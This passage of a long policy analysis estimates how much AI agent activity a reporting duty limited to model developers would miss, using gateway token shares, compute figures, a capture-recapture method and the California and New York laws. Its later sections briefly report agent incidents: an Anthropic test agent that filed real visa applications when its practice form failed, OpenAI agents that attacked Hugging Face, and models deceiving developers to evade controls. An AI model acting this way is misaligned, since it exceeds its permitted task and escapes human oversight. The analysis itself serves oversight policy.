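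The claim is weaker for open-weight models. Neither Hugging Face's analysis agents in July nor an agent running on Muse Glimmer at home would have appeared in traffic to an outside host. Bollinger and colleagues see outsiders' shrinking view of agents as a reason to build monitoring now. But a traffic-based count would fall if agents moved to private servers, even if they were doing more work.

Canale and Soulis's catalogue of hosts to watch includes 50 entries for model providers, 29 for companies that host models, 25 for services that resell access to many models, and 15 for gateways and relays. Monitoring only the largest providers would miss some of the traffic to these hosts, and the list would need constant updating. Canale and Soulis also point out that a connection to a host looks much the same whether a person is chatting with a model or an agent is deleting files.

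The other methods can find some self-hosted agents that traffic monitoring misses. An agent that uses downloaded weights may install a public tool, sign a commit in a public project or run on an office computer that the employer scans. But if someone runs Muse Glimmer at home to sort private files and installs one MCP server from NPM, that download may be the only trace an outsider could find. It would be one of the millions in Stein's figures, and an outsider couldn't tell from it whether the agent made ten tool calls or ten thousand.

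## How large might the unobserved share be?

The unobserved share of agent activity depends on who must report and on the unit of measurement. In June 2026, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on one large gateway but accounted for just under 4% of the spending. If only the developers of closed models had been required to report, their figures would have left out those shares of the gateway's activity.

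The gateway belongs to Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, and customers use it to reach models from many developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July, when the open-weight share rose to 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending. Vercel values every request at the developer's published list price, so the spending figures ignore discounts.

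The reporting rule matters as much as the unit. Vercel's open-weight share includes only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese developers that run their own models. They receive the requests that make up the 36%, so a rule that bound every model developer would cover those tokens if regulators could enforce it in China. It would still miss requests for open models that another company hosts, such as a copy of Qwen or gpt-oss. Vercel counts those requests in the other 64%, which is why it calls its method conservative.

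| Who must report | July tokens left out | July spending left out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | At least 36% | At least 8.6% |
| All model developers, in every country | Open models run by other hosts, and closed models run by resellers (no figure) | The same (no figure) |
| Gateways | None | None |

Counting by runs can give a third figure. If the invoicing company in the invented run had bought its closed model directly from the developer, coverage would have been 10% by calls. Coverage by runs would have been 100% if seeing part of a run counts, and zero if the developer must see all of it.

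### One gateway, month by month

The open-weight share on Vercel's gateway kept rising after July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put it at 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending in August. In September it exceeded 71% of tokens and reached about 23% of spending, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that reproduces Vercel's data. A 19 October headline from the German technology news service heise online supports the September token figure, reporting that the share had passed 70% for the first time (*Vercel-Index*, 2026).

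| Month (2026) | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price of an open-weight token, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 17% |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 13% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | about 12% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In September, for example, open-weight models accounted for 71% of tokens and 23% of spending, while all other models accounted for 29% and 77%. An open-weight token therefore cost, on average, about an eighth as much as a token from other models.

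These figures change too quickly to support a lasting estimate. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives daily readings of 28.4% on 24 June and 62% on 22 August. Vercel also revises its figures for earlier months. Its July report gave April's open-weight share as 11%, but its September report gave it as 13%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

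DeepSeek caused much of the early rise. Its share of the gateway's tokens grew from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Vercel traces most of this shift to consumer-facing work. Among tokens used by personal assistants, Google's share fell by more than half in a month and DeepSeek's more than tripled. A few large assistant apps could cause a shift like that by changing their default model, even if most customers changed nothing.

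Spending shares can also change sharply. Anthropic took 64% of the gateway's spending in August, according to TechCentral.ie, and at least 61% in every month from December to August. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, which covers the November edition, puts Anthropic's share at about 32%, half its December level. Customers may have moved to cheaper models, Vercel may have changed how it counts, or both. If the method changed, September's 23% may not be comparable with June's 4% either.

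### Tokens, requests and runs

Not all of this traffic comes from agents. Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index* measured how many requests ended in a tool call. In April 2026, these made up 22.2% of requests and contained 58.9% of tokens, up from 11.4% and 31.6% six months earlier.

Tool calls are only a rough guide to how much use comes from agents. A chatbot that looks up the weather makes a tool call, though few people would call it an agent. An agent's closing message to its user contains no tool call, so the request that produced it counts as ordinary chat, even if that request includes the whole history of the run.

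Vercel states that requests with tool calls use about 2.6 times as many tokens on average as other requests, but the ratio calculated from its percentages is about five, because the other 77.8% of requests contain 41.1% of the tokens. The ratio is 2.65 only when requests with tool calls are compared with the average for all requests, including themselves.

Agents use so many tokens because most requests repeat the conversation so far. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history. In a run of 100 calls, the first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000, for a total of 5.05 million. Ten separate runs of ten calls would use only 550,000. Real scaffolds shorten the history with summaries, and hosts often charge less for repeated text, but the number of tokens processed still rises much faster than the number of actions.

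Token shares therefore give long runs even more weight than tool-call shares do. If people use cheap open models for long routine stretches and closed models for short, difficult ones, the open-weight share will be highest by tokens, lower by calls, and lowest by runs. A new model can also raise the token share without any additional requests. According to Vercel, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July for long agent tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5.

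Counting requests has the opposite weakness, because a tiny request counts as much as a huge one. Clubic reports that decision models, which classify or score something instead of writing text, received nearly a third of the gateway's requests by the November edition. Many of these may be small checks inside a larger program.

Vercel publishes the open-weight share and the tool-call share separately, so the open-weight share of agents' tokens is unknown. In April, open models had 13% of all tokens on the revised count. Their share of the tokens in tool-call requests was therefore between zero, if none of their tokens were in such requests, and 22%, if all of them were (13 divided by 58.9).

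By September the limits would be much higher. Models outside Vercel's open-weight count, including closed models, had only about 29% of tokens. If tool-call requests still accounted for 58.9% of all tokens, those models could have supplied at most 49% of the tool-call tokens, and open models at least 51%. The 58.9% figure is from April, and the share had been rising.

Coding gives a more direct view because agents probably do most of the coding on the gateway. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of coding spending. A reporting duty on closed-model developers would have missed at least DeepSeek's share of the tokens, but less than a fifth of the spending.

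### Why gateway customers are a poor sample

A second gateway, OpenRouter, provides the best-known figures on open models. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reports on a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that covered 100 trillion tokens. Closed models accounted for about 70% of use. Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly tokens over 2025 and rose to nearly 30% during the year. Other countries' open models averaged 13.7%. The study measured only OpenRouter's traffic, though the article describes these as shares of global use.

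OpenRouter has since grown so much that it now handles as many tokens in about 12 days as the whole study covered. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates its traffic at roughly 250 trillion tokens a month in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026 while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. The average price of a paid token therefore fell by 83%.

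The same article reports that Chinese developers supplied 75% of OpenRouter's tokens over two weeks in late 2026, and American developers 17%. A developer's nationality is only a proxy for whether its models are open-weight, because American companies also publish weights and some Chinese models are closed. OpenRouter's growth figures do not separate open models from closed ones.

People who use gateways differ from other users in how often they switch models, which is the habit that matters here. A gateway's main attraction is that customers can change models by editing one line. In July, three in four of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* describes a typical model as peaking within four weeks of launch, with a "half-life" of about six weeks. Clubic warns that customers who chose a tool for easy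 switching are likely to switch often.

These gateway samples miss companies whose programmers all use Claude Code on a subscription or whose staff use agents inside ChatGPT, so they probably overstate the open-weight share of the whole market. Spending through gateways also suggests that most of the market is outside them. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, so Sacra's estimate of $140 million in annual revenue implies that customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic alone was approaching $45 billion in annual revenue by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

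Consumer figures favour closed models more strongly. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models had over 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. Their share of app downloads was 81% in the third quarter of 2026. Many of those visits and apps are for ordinary chat, so these figures are weak evidence of how agents are used.

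Data from Ramp, whose cards and software American businesses use to pay their bills, show a shift in the same direction as the gateway data. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Fortune (2026). However, models outside the frontier can also be closed. If a customer moves from OpenAI's most expensive model to its cheapest, a duty on OpenAI would still cover the requests.

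Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 1% of the businesses in its data supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. The median company spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, whereas the median in the top 1% spends about $10,200. A share based on spending therefore mostly describes those few firms. If some of them moved their agents to open models, the national figure would change even if the typical company changed nothing.

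### What hosts and downloads add

Some hosts of open models publish their own token totals, which are larger than the gateways'. Constellation Research found in August that Together AI reported more than 400 trillion tokens a month and Fireworks AI more than 40 trillion a day. The table shows Fireworks' figure for a 30-day month.

| Company | Part in the traffic | Tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Gateway | Over 100 trillion |
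| OpenRouter | Gateway | About 250 trillion (Sacra's estimate) |
| Together AI | Host | Over 400 trillion |
| Fireworks AI | Host | Over 1,200 trillion |

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because when a gateway passes a request to a host, both count it. They also cover different months, and companies may count repeated text differently. Constellation Research puts Together's total nine months earlier at roughly 30 billion. That would mean growth of more than 13,000-fold, so the intended figure may have been 30 trillion.

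Even so, these totals suggest that two hosts may process several times as much traffic as two well-known gateways. Much of that traffic is invisible to the models' original developers. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Turning these totals into a market share would require figures from the closed developers, counted in the same way, and an estimate of how much of each total comes from agents.

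Download counts, such as those in Lambert and Brand's ATOM Report, don't solve this problem, because a download has no fixed relation to use. Meta measured Muse Glimmer at 50 tokens a second on an Apple laptop chip. At that speed, one download could be a copy that runs day and night and writes 4.3 million tokens a day, or a copy that someone tried once and that wrote perhaps a few hundred.

Counts of modified models have the same weakness. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face has counted over 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with about 180 to 210 new ones each day in the first seven months of 2026. Building a variant takes more commitment than downloading a model, but a variant may still have no users.

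### Limits from computing power

Computing power sets a different kind of limit on the unobserved share, because every model needs chips to run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's resources, estimated how much of the world's AI computing power the largest developers used at the end of 2025. It counted chips in units of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two.

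By that measure, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of the year. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together that is roughly 20% to 30% of the total in operation, depending on installation time.

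Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are harder to separate from the companies' other businesses. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI computing, but Google rents out much of its share, and both run large recommendation systems. Epoch AI's first guess is that the laboratories use about half of what the companies own, or 15% of the world's total. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may add up to another 5%. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

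It does not follow that more than half of agent activity takes place elsewhere. Epoch AI's candidates for the rest include smaller language-model companies and hosts of open weights, but also systems that choose posts for a social media feed, generate images and video, or support biology and robotics. Few of those systems are agents. Chips also spend time training models, which involves agents only in part.

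The share of agent computing done outside the five developers depends heavily on how everyone else uses the remaining chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five developers use 45% of the world's computing and devote a third of it to running agents, which is 15% of the world total. If everyone else devotes a tenth of the other 55% to agents, that adds 5.5% of the world total, and their share of agent computing is 27%. Their share is 10% if they devote only 3% of their computing to agents, and 55% if they devote a third, as the five developers do.

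Even 55% would not be a firm upper limit, because it measures computing power, and a small model can process many more tokens on the same chip than a large one. Epoch AI counts chips in data centres, so the estimate leaves out agents on laptops and home graphics cards. Its figures are also from the end of 2025, before the growth in open-weight traffic on the gateways. But Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share of computing, since both have been growing faster than the industry. That would lower the outsiders' share if agent use were proportional to computing power.

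### A worked example

Because no source measures the whole market, an invented one is useful for seeing what drives coverage. Suppose agents' tool calls divide as follows:

- 50% occur in closed-model developers' own products, such as Claude Code;
- 30% come from third-party scaffolds that use closed models directly through the developers' interfaces;
- 15% come from agents on open-weight models at commercial hosts;
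- 5% come from self-hosted agents.

If only closed-model developers must report, they can follow whole runs in their own products, which account for 50% of calls. They also receive the 30% of calls that come from third-party scaffolds, but as separate requests that are hard to join into runs. Coverage is therefore 50% if a report has to describe whole runs and 80% if it only has to count calls. If inference hosts must report too, they add the 15% of calls that go to hosted open-weight models, which raises coverage by call count to 95%. Coverage of whole runs stays at 50%, because the hosts have the same difficulty joining requests.

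The inputs in the table change one at a time. The first four numeric columns are percentages of all calls, and the last three show coverage.

| Case | Developers' own products | Closed models, third-party scaffolds | Hosted open weights | Self-hosted | Closed developers report: whole runs | Closed developers report: calls | Developers and hosts report: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
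| A third of third-party use goes through cloud resellers | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 70 | 95 |
| Users move to third-party scaffolds | 30 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 80 | 95 |
| Self-hosting doubles | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Hosted open weights dominate | 15 | 10 | 70 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 95 |

For a rule that binds only closed-model developers, the most important input is the share of agent use that runs on open-weight models at commercial hosts, because it has by far the widest plausible range. Each percentage point that moves out of the developers' view lowers coverage equally, whichever input it comes from. The last row sets this share at 70%, close to the September figure on Vercel's gateway, and coverage by calls falls from 80% to 25%. The true share for all agents is probably lower, since gateway customers switch models readily, but nobody has measured it.

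Resale matters less but is not negligible. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers would raise OpenAI's computing total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Those chips only answer customers' requests, whereas OpenAI also uses its own for training and research. Assuming OpenAI uses half its own computing to answer requests, Microsoft would handle about a third of all requests to OpenAI's models, measured by computing power. The second row uses that share for closed models under third-party scaffolds.

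Once hosts must report too, resale and hosted open weights no longer add to the gap in calls, which equals the self-hosted share. The gateway, host and spending figures don't measure that share. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt hosted open models faster than self-hosted ones because hosts manage the hardware. If that is right, self-hosting may remain a small part of companies' use. The prediction does not cover individuals who run models on their own computers.

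Measuring coverage by spending instead of calls would make the developer-only rule look much better. Suppose each call uses the same number of tokens and an open-weight token costs an eighth as much as a closed one, as on Vercel's gateway in September. In the starting case, about 98% of what deployers pay hosts and developers would be for closed models. In the last row, the share would still be 74%, although closed models handle only 25% of the calls. These percentages exclude self-hosted agents, because their owners pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. A regulator that relied on spending could therefore conclude that a rule covers most activity when it misses most actions.

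### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Statisticians have a method for estimating the size of a population when every available list is incomplete. Biologists use it for wild animals. For example, they mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same calculation could estimate how many agents appear on no list.

Suppose one list contains 400 agents and a second, drawn up independently, contains 300. Sixty agents are on both. The first list caught 60 of the 300 agents on the second, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all agents, the first list should also contain about 20% of all agents, so its 400 entries imply a total of 2,000. In general, where *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number on both, the estimated total is

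*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

In this example, the estimated total is 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000 agents. The two lists together contain 640 different agents (400 plus 300, minus the 60 counted twice), so an estimated 1,360 are on neither.

The margin of error is wide even when the assumptions hold. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a small bias, gives a total of about 1,980, with a 95% range of roughly 1,570 to 2,380. The range depends heavily on the overlap, which is only 60 agents.

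The assumption that the lists are independent often fails because some agents are easier to find than others. A coding agent that installs public tools and signs its commits may appear in both a tool registry's records and a search of public code, while an agent that sorts invoices may appear in neither. Lists that tend to catch the same agents overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. If the true total is 2,000 but the lists share 120 agents instead of 60, the formula gives only 1,000, and the estimated number on neither list falls from 1,360 to 420.

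The estimate is too high when the lists tend to catch different agents. A list of browser agents and a list of coding agents might share only 30 entries, which would give an estimate of 4,000. Failing to recognise the same agent on both lists also inflates the estimate. If half of the 60 shared agents appear under different names, the number of matches falls to 30 and the estimate doubles. This is a serious practical problem because agents seldom have stable identifiers and many products run on the same model.

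The population should also stay roughly the same while the lists are compiled. An agent may run for ten minutes and never again, so if researchers made one list in June and the other in September, many agents on the first could not have appeared on the second. The overlap would be too small, and the estimate could include agents that never existed at the same time. Researchers would also have to decide whether a product, an installation or a single run counts as one agent.

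Robbes and colleagues' higher estimate of agent use on GitHub, 28.7%, comes from the same formula, but it counts projects rather than agents. It is not clear that anyone has applied the method to running agents.

Better lists of the same kind cannot solve the problem that self-hosted agents pose, because the formula estimates only the population that had some chance of appearing on the lists. Suppose the 2,000 agents in the example all use public tools or public code, and another 500 run on home computers with private tools and private files. Those 500 could not have appeared on either list, so they would not change the lists' lengths or overlap. The formula would give 2,000 whether there were 500 of these agents or 50,000.

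## What would a duty on model developers alone miss?

A reporting duty that binds only model developers would miss some agent activity and record other activity with the wrong details. California and New York have already written laws of this kind for incidents and risks. Neither state requires activity figures, but a legislator who wanted them could also require them only from developers, so these laws are a good test of what a developer-only duty would leave out.

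### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to frontier developers, meaning organisations that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and other major changes as well as in the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

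The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, New York requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of their own models. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of any critical safety incident.

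*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the deadlines for reporting incidents. In the table, the information on who receives California's reports comes from an analysis by the California Legislature, and the size of the state's fines comes from a CNA news explainer.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same |
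| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours, to a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027.

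Few events count as critical safety incidents. The final text published by the New York State Senate lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

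Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states define a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta judged that no case of an agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met that threshold. A developer that knew everything about the July intrusion at Hugging Face might therefore have had nothing to report under either state's law.

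According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, a New York incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. None of these required parts covers the scaffold, the deployer or the approvals a person gave.

Companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other developers' models fall outside the New York definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A duty limited in this way would cover none of the calls in the invented run about Swiss francs. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps ask developers for activity figures without a new statute, but extending the duty to hosts or deployers would probably need one.

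### The federal position

In September 2026, no federal law generally required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to CNA's explainer. Older laws apply only when the behaviour has certain consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice of breaches that expose certain personal data. These duties apply to any company that suffers the breach, so they already cover deployers in some cases.

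The government's position hardened in October, after Anthropic reported incidents involving its own test agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

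On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier, declared that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. (The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.) The demand applies to all AI companies. The task force called it "not optional" but did not say how it would enforce it or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

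Officials then began to work out what the demand meant. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process. On 17 October, eight days after the "not optional" statement, task force head Jay Clayton discussed the visa case in a television interview. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. On 4 November, Michael promised to set out all the laws that apply to American AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

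The task force met again on 12 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian article that relays Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, describes a similar offer to critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies. This second version would encourage reports from organisations that agents attack as well as from developers. In both accounts, the government was offering protection in return for reports, a month after it had called reporting compulsory. Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents.

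Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October for handling incidents while training or testing agents. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, although deployers can also use them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

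The agencies' document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition also covers near-misses, so it would catch many more events than the state laws do. But it excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example through instructions hidden in a web page.

### What falls outside the duty

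The state laws impose no duties on a developer whose models all took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so reports would miss any agents that run on its models. The threshold measures how much computing went into training, but the amount of agent activity depends on how many people use the model afterwards. A large company's models can also be exempt, because New York's incident duty covers only a developer's frontier models. Meta earns far more than $500 million a year, but if it trained Muse Glimmer, its model for agents on home computers, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, New York would not require it to report an accident involving that model.

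Foreign developers raise problems of enforcement as well as definition. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so on paper it can apply to a Chinese company whose model New Yorkers use. But it would be much harder to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets.

A regulator might not know whether a foreign model crosses the threshold. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, training would take about 145 uninterrupted days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Newer chips would take much less time, and a shorter run at the same rate would stay below the threshold,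 so a regulator couldn't tell from the number of chips alone whether a model crosses it.

If no American regulator could enforce the duty against Moonshot, all activity on its models would be missing, even the requests that Moonshot receives on its own servers. If a regulator could enforce it, the figures would cover those servers but not the copies of Moonshot's Kimi models that American companies host.

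Modified copies of a model can be attributed to the wrong developer or to none. New York requires a developer to report an incident involving "one of its frontier models", but that phrase does not specify when a modified copy stops being the original developer's model. In California, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer must therefore provide a transparency report when it releases a frontier model's weights, but a report written at release cannot describe what people later do with their copies.

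Before New York settled the final text of its law, Berman and Oberfield (2025) described one concession in it in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. A party that reports an incident can distinguish what it controlled from what a third party controlled. If the final law keeps this, Moonshot could report an accident with Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and add that Cursor had changed the model, but only if someone told Moonshot about the accident.

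California counts computing power cumulatively, so a modified model could also qualify as a frontier model when the original did not. Cursor attributed about a quarter of the computing power in Composer 2 to the original, which Moonshot trained. If Moonshot used 3 × 10²⁵ operations (a hypothetical figure), Composer 2 would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold, although neither company used that many itself. A regulator would have to decide whether Cursor had trained a frontier model or only modified an existing model.

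A duty on model developers alone would miss self-hosted agents altogether, even if the model's developer is large, American and well above the threshold. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a self-hosted agent causes harm, nobody may ever tell the developer, and the period would never begin. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to New York's office, so a victim could report an incident the developer doesn't know about. But the victim would have to know that a frontier model was involved, and the harm would have to be among the four listed kinds. Public reports also could not supply the total number of runs, because ordinary activity has no victims to report it.

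When a run uses several models, developers could report the right number of calls but would count the run more than once. Incidents in such runs would be even harder to report. Suppose both developers in the invented run had hosted their own models, and the open-weight model had deleted the invoicing company's customer records while following the closed model's plan. The closed model's developer would have the plan, and the open-weight model's developer would have the command that deleted the records. Each developer could reasonably conclude that the other's model was at fault and that it had nothing to report itself.

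When a third-party scaffold sends its requests straight to a closed model's developer, the developer can count every call but can only estimate approvals and effects. Whether an event is a control incident under the federal definition depends on what the operator told the agent to do and what limits it set. If an agent emails a customer list to a supplier, that could be an instructed task, a control incident or the result of an attacker's hidden instructions. The developer can usually tell which for its own test agents because it wrote the task, but for a customer's agent it may need information from the deployer.

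### The testing exemption of August 2026

The United States has also distinguished between models by how developers release them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told leading American AI companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' version of the report singles out Chinese developers but also describes the exemption as applying to open-weight models in general. The government had not published the framework and was considering keeping it private.

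There are reasons to accept this exemption. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants to support American open-source AI and argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and quickly become obsolete. A Chinese developer would probably not have volunteered its models anyway. Once open weights are public, the government can also download and test them without anyone's permission, which it cannot do with a closed model.

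But testing after publication comes too late to change the copies people have already downloaded, so the exemption removes early testing from the models that are hardest to monitor later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and would benefit from stricter rules for its open competitors.

A reporting duty with the same boundary would leave out even the requests that developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek receive on their own servers.

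### The case for a narrow duty

A supporter of a developer-only duty could accept these gaps and still argue that it would cover most of the risk. Almost all of the 30 prominent products in the 2025 AI Agent Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Open models also trail the frontier, by about four months overall and by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 figure. If these figures are right, a dangerous new ability should usually appear first at a company that has to report. It may appear there months before release, while the developer is using the model internally and no host, scaffold maker or customer could observe it. Everyone else could then learn from the company's reports what downloadable models will soon be able to do.

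A few large firms are also much easier to supervise than millions of deployers. They have lawyers, security teams and enough money to pay a fine, and the six that signed the White House accord have already agreed to hire auditors. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop has none of these resources, and no inspector could check every laptop. A duty on everybody would produce a vast number of reports about routine edits and tests, and the people most worth watching would not file any.

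A duty on developers alone would also make responsibility clear. Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." If several parties shared the duty, each might assume that another had reported.

The known incidents support this position. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and reached Australia's Medicare portal, and the visa applications came from Anthropic's agents. In each case, a duty on the developer would have applied to the company with the best records.

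The argument can be put in numbers. Let *c* be the share of tool calls that developers can report and *r* the average risk of one of those calls divided by the average risk of a call they miss. The share of total risk that the duty covers is then

*c* × *r* / (*c* × *r* + 1 − *c*).

Suppose developers see only 30% of calls. If those calls are on average ten times as risky as the rest, a duty on developers covers 81% of the risk. If they are twice as risky, it covers 46%, and if they are equally risky, 30%. The duty covers at least half of the risk only if the calls developers see are at least about 2.3 times as risky as the rest. If developers see 80% of calls, as in the starting case of the earlier worked example, the duty covers 80% of the risk even when the calls they see are no riskier than the rest.

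The case for a narrow duty therefore depends on *r*, which nobody has measured. Anthropic scored the risk of calls to its own models, but no comparable scores exist for open models run by commercial hosts or on private machines.

### Why the duty might cover less of the risk

A model's ability is only one influence on *r*, because the risk of a call also depends on what the agent can access and who is watching it. An older open model with permission to change a hospital's records can do more harm than a frontier model that drafts emails for a person to read. The deployer and the scaffold's maker largely decide how much autonomy an agent has, and cheap models suit long runs that people supervise less closely. So the calls that developers miss could be riskier than the ones they see. If developers see 30% of calls, and those calls are on average half as risky as the rest, the duty covers only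 about 18% of the risk.

Misuse could lower the figure further. People who remove a downloaded model's safety training and run it privately may make few calls, but those calls would be among the most dangerous.

Open models trail closed ones by four months, which gives regulators little time to use developers' reports. The Super Intelligence Force has about that long, 120 days, to write its recommendations. New York's office will begin publishing aggregate information about incidents in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. If the gap stays the same, open models will by then have matched the frontier models of early September 2027, so many of the incidents in the first report would involve abilities already available in models that anybody could download.

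With the longer gap, open models would match the best closed models of July 2026 on cyber tasks in January or February 2027. Closed models will have improved by then, but the older ability will still be dangerous wherever defences have not improved, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into a poorly protected company.

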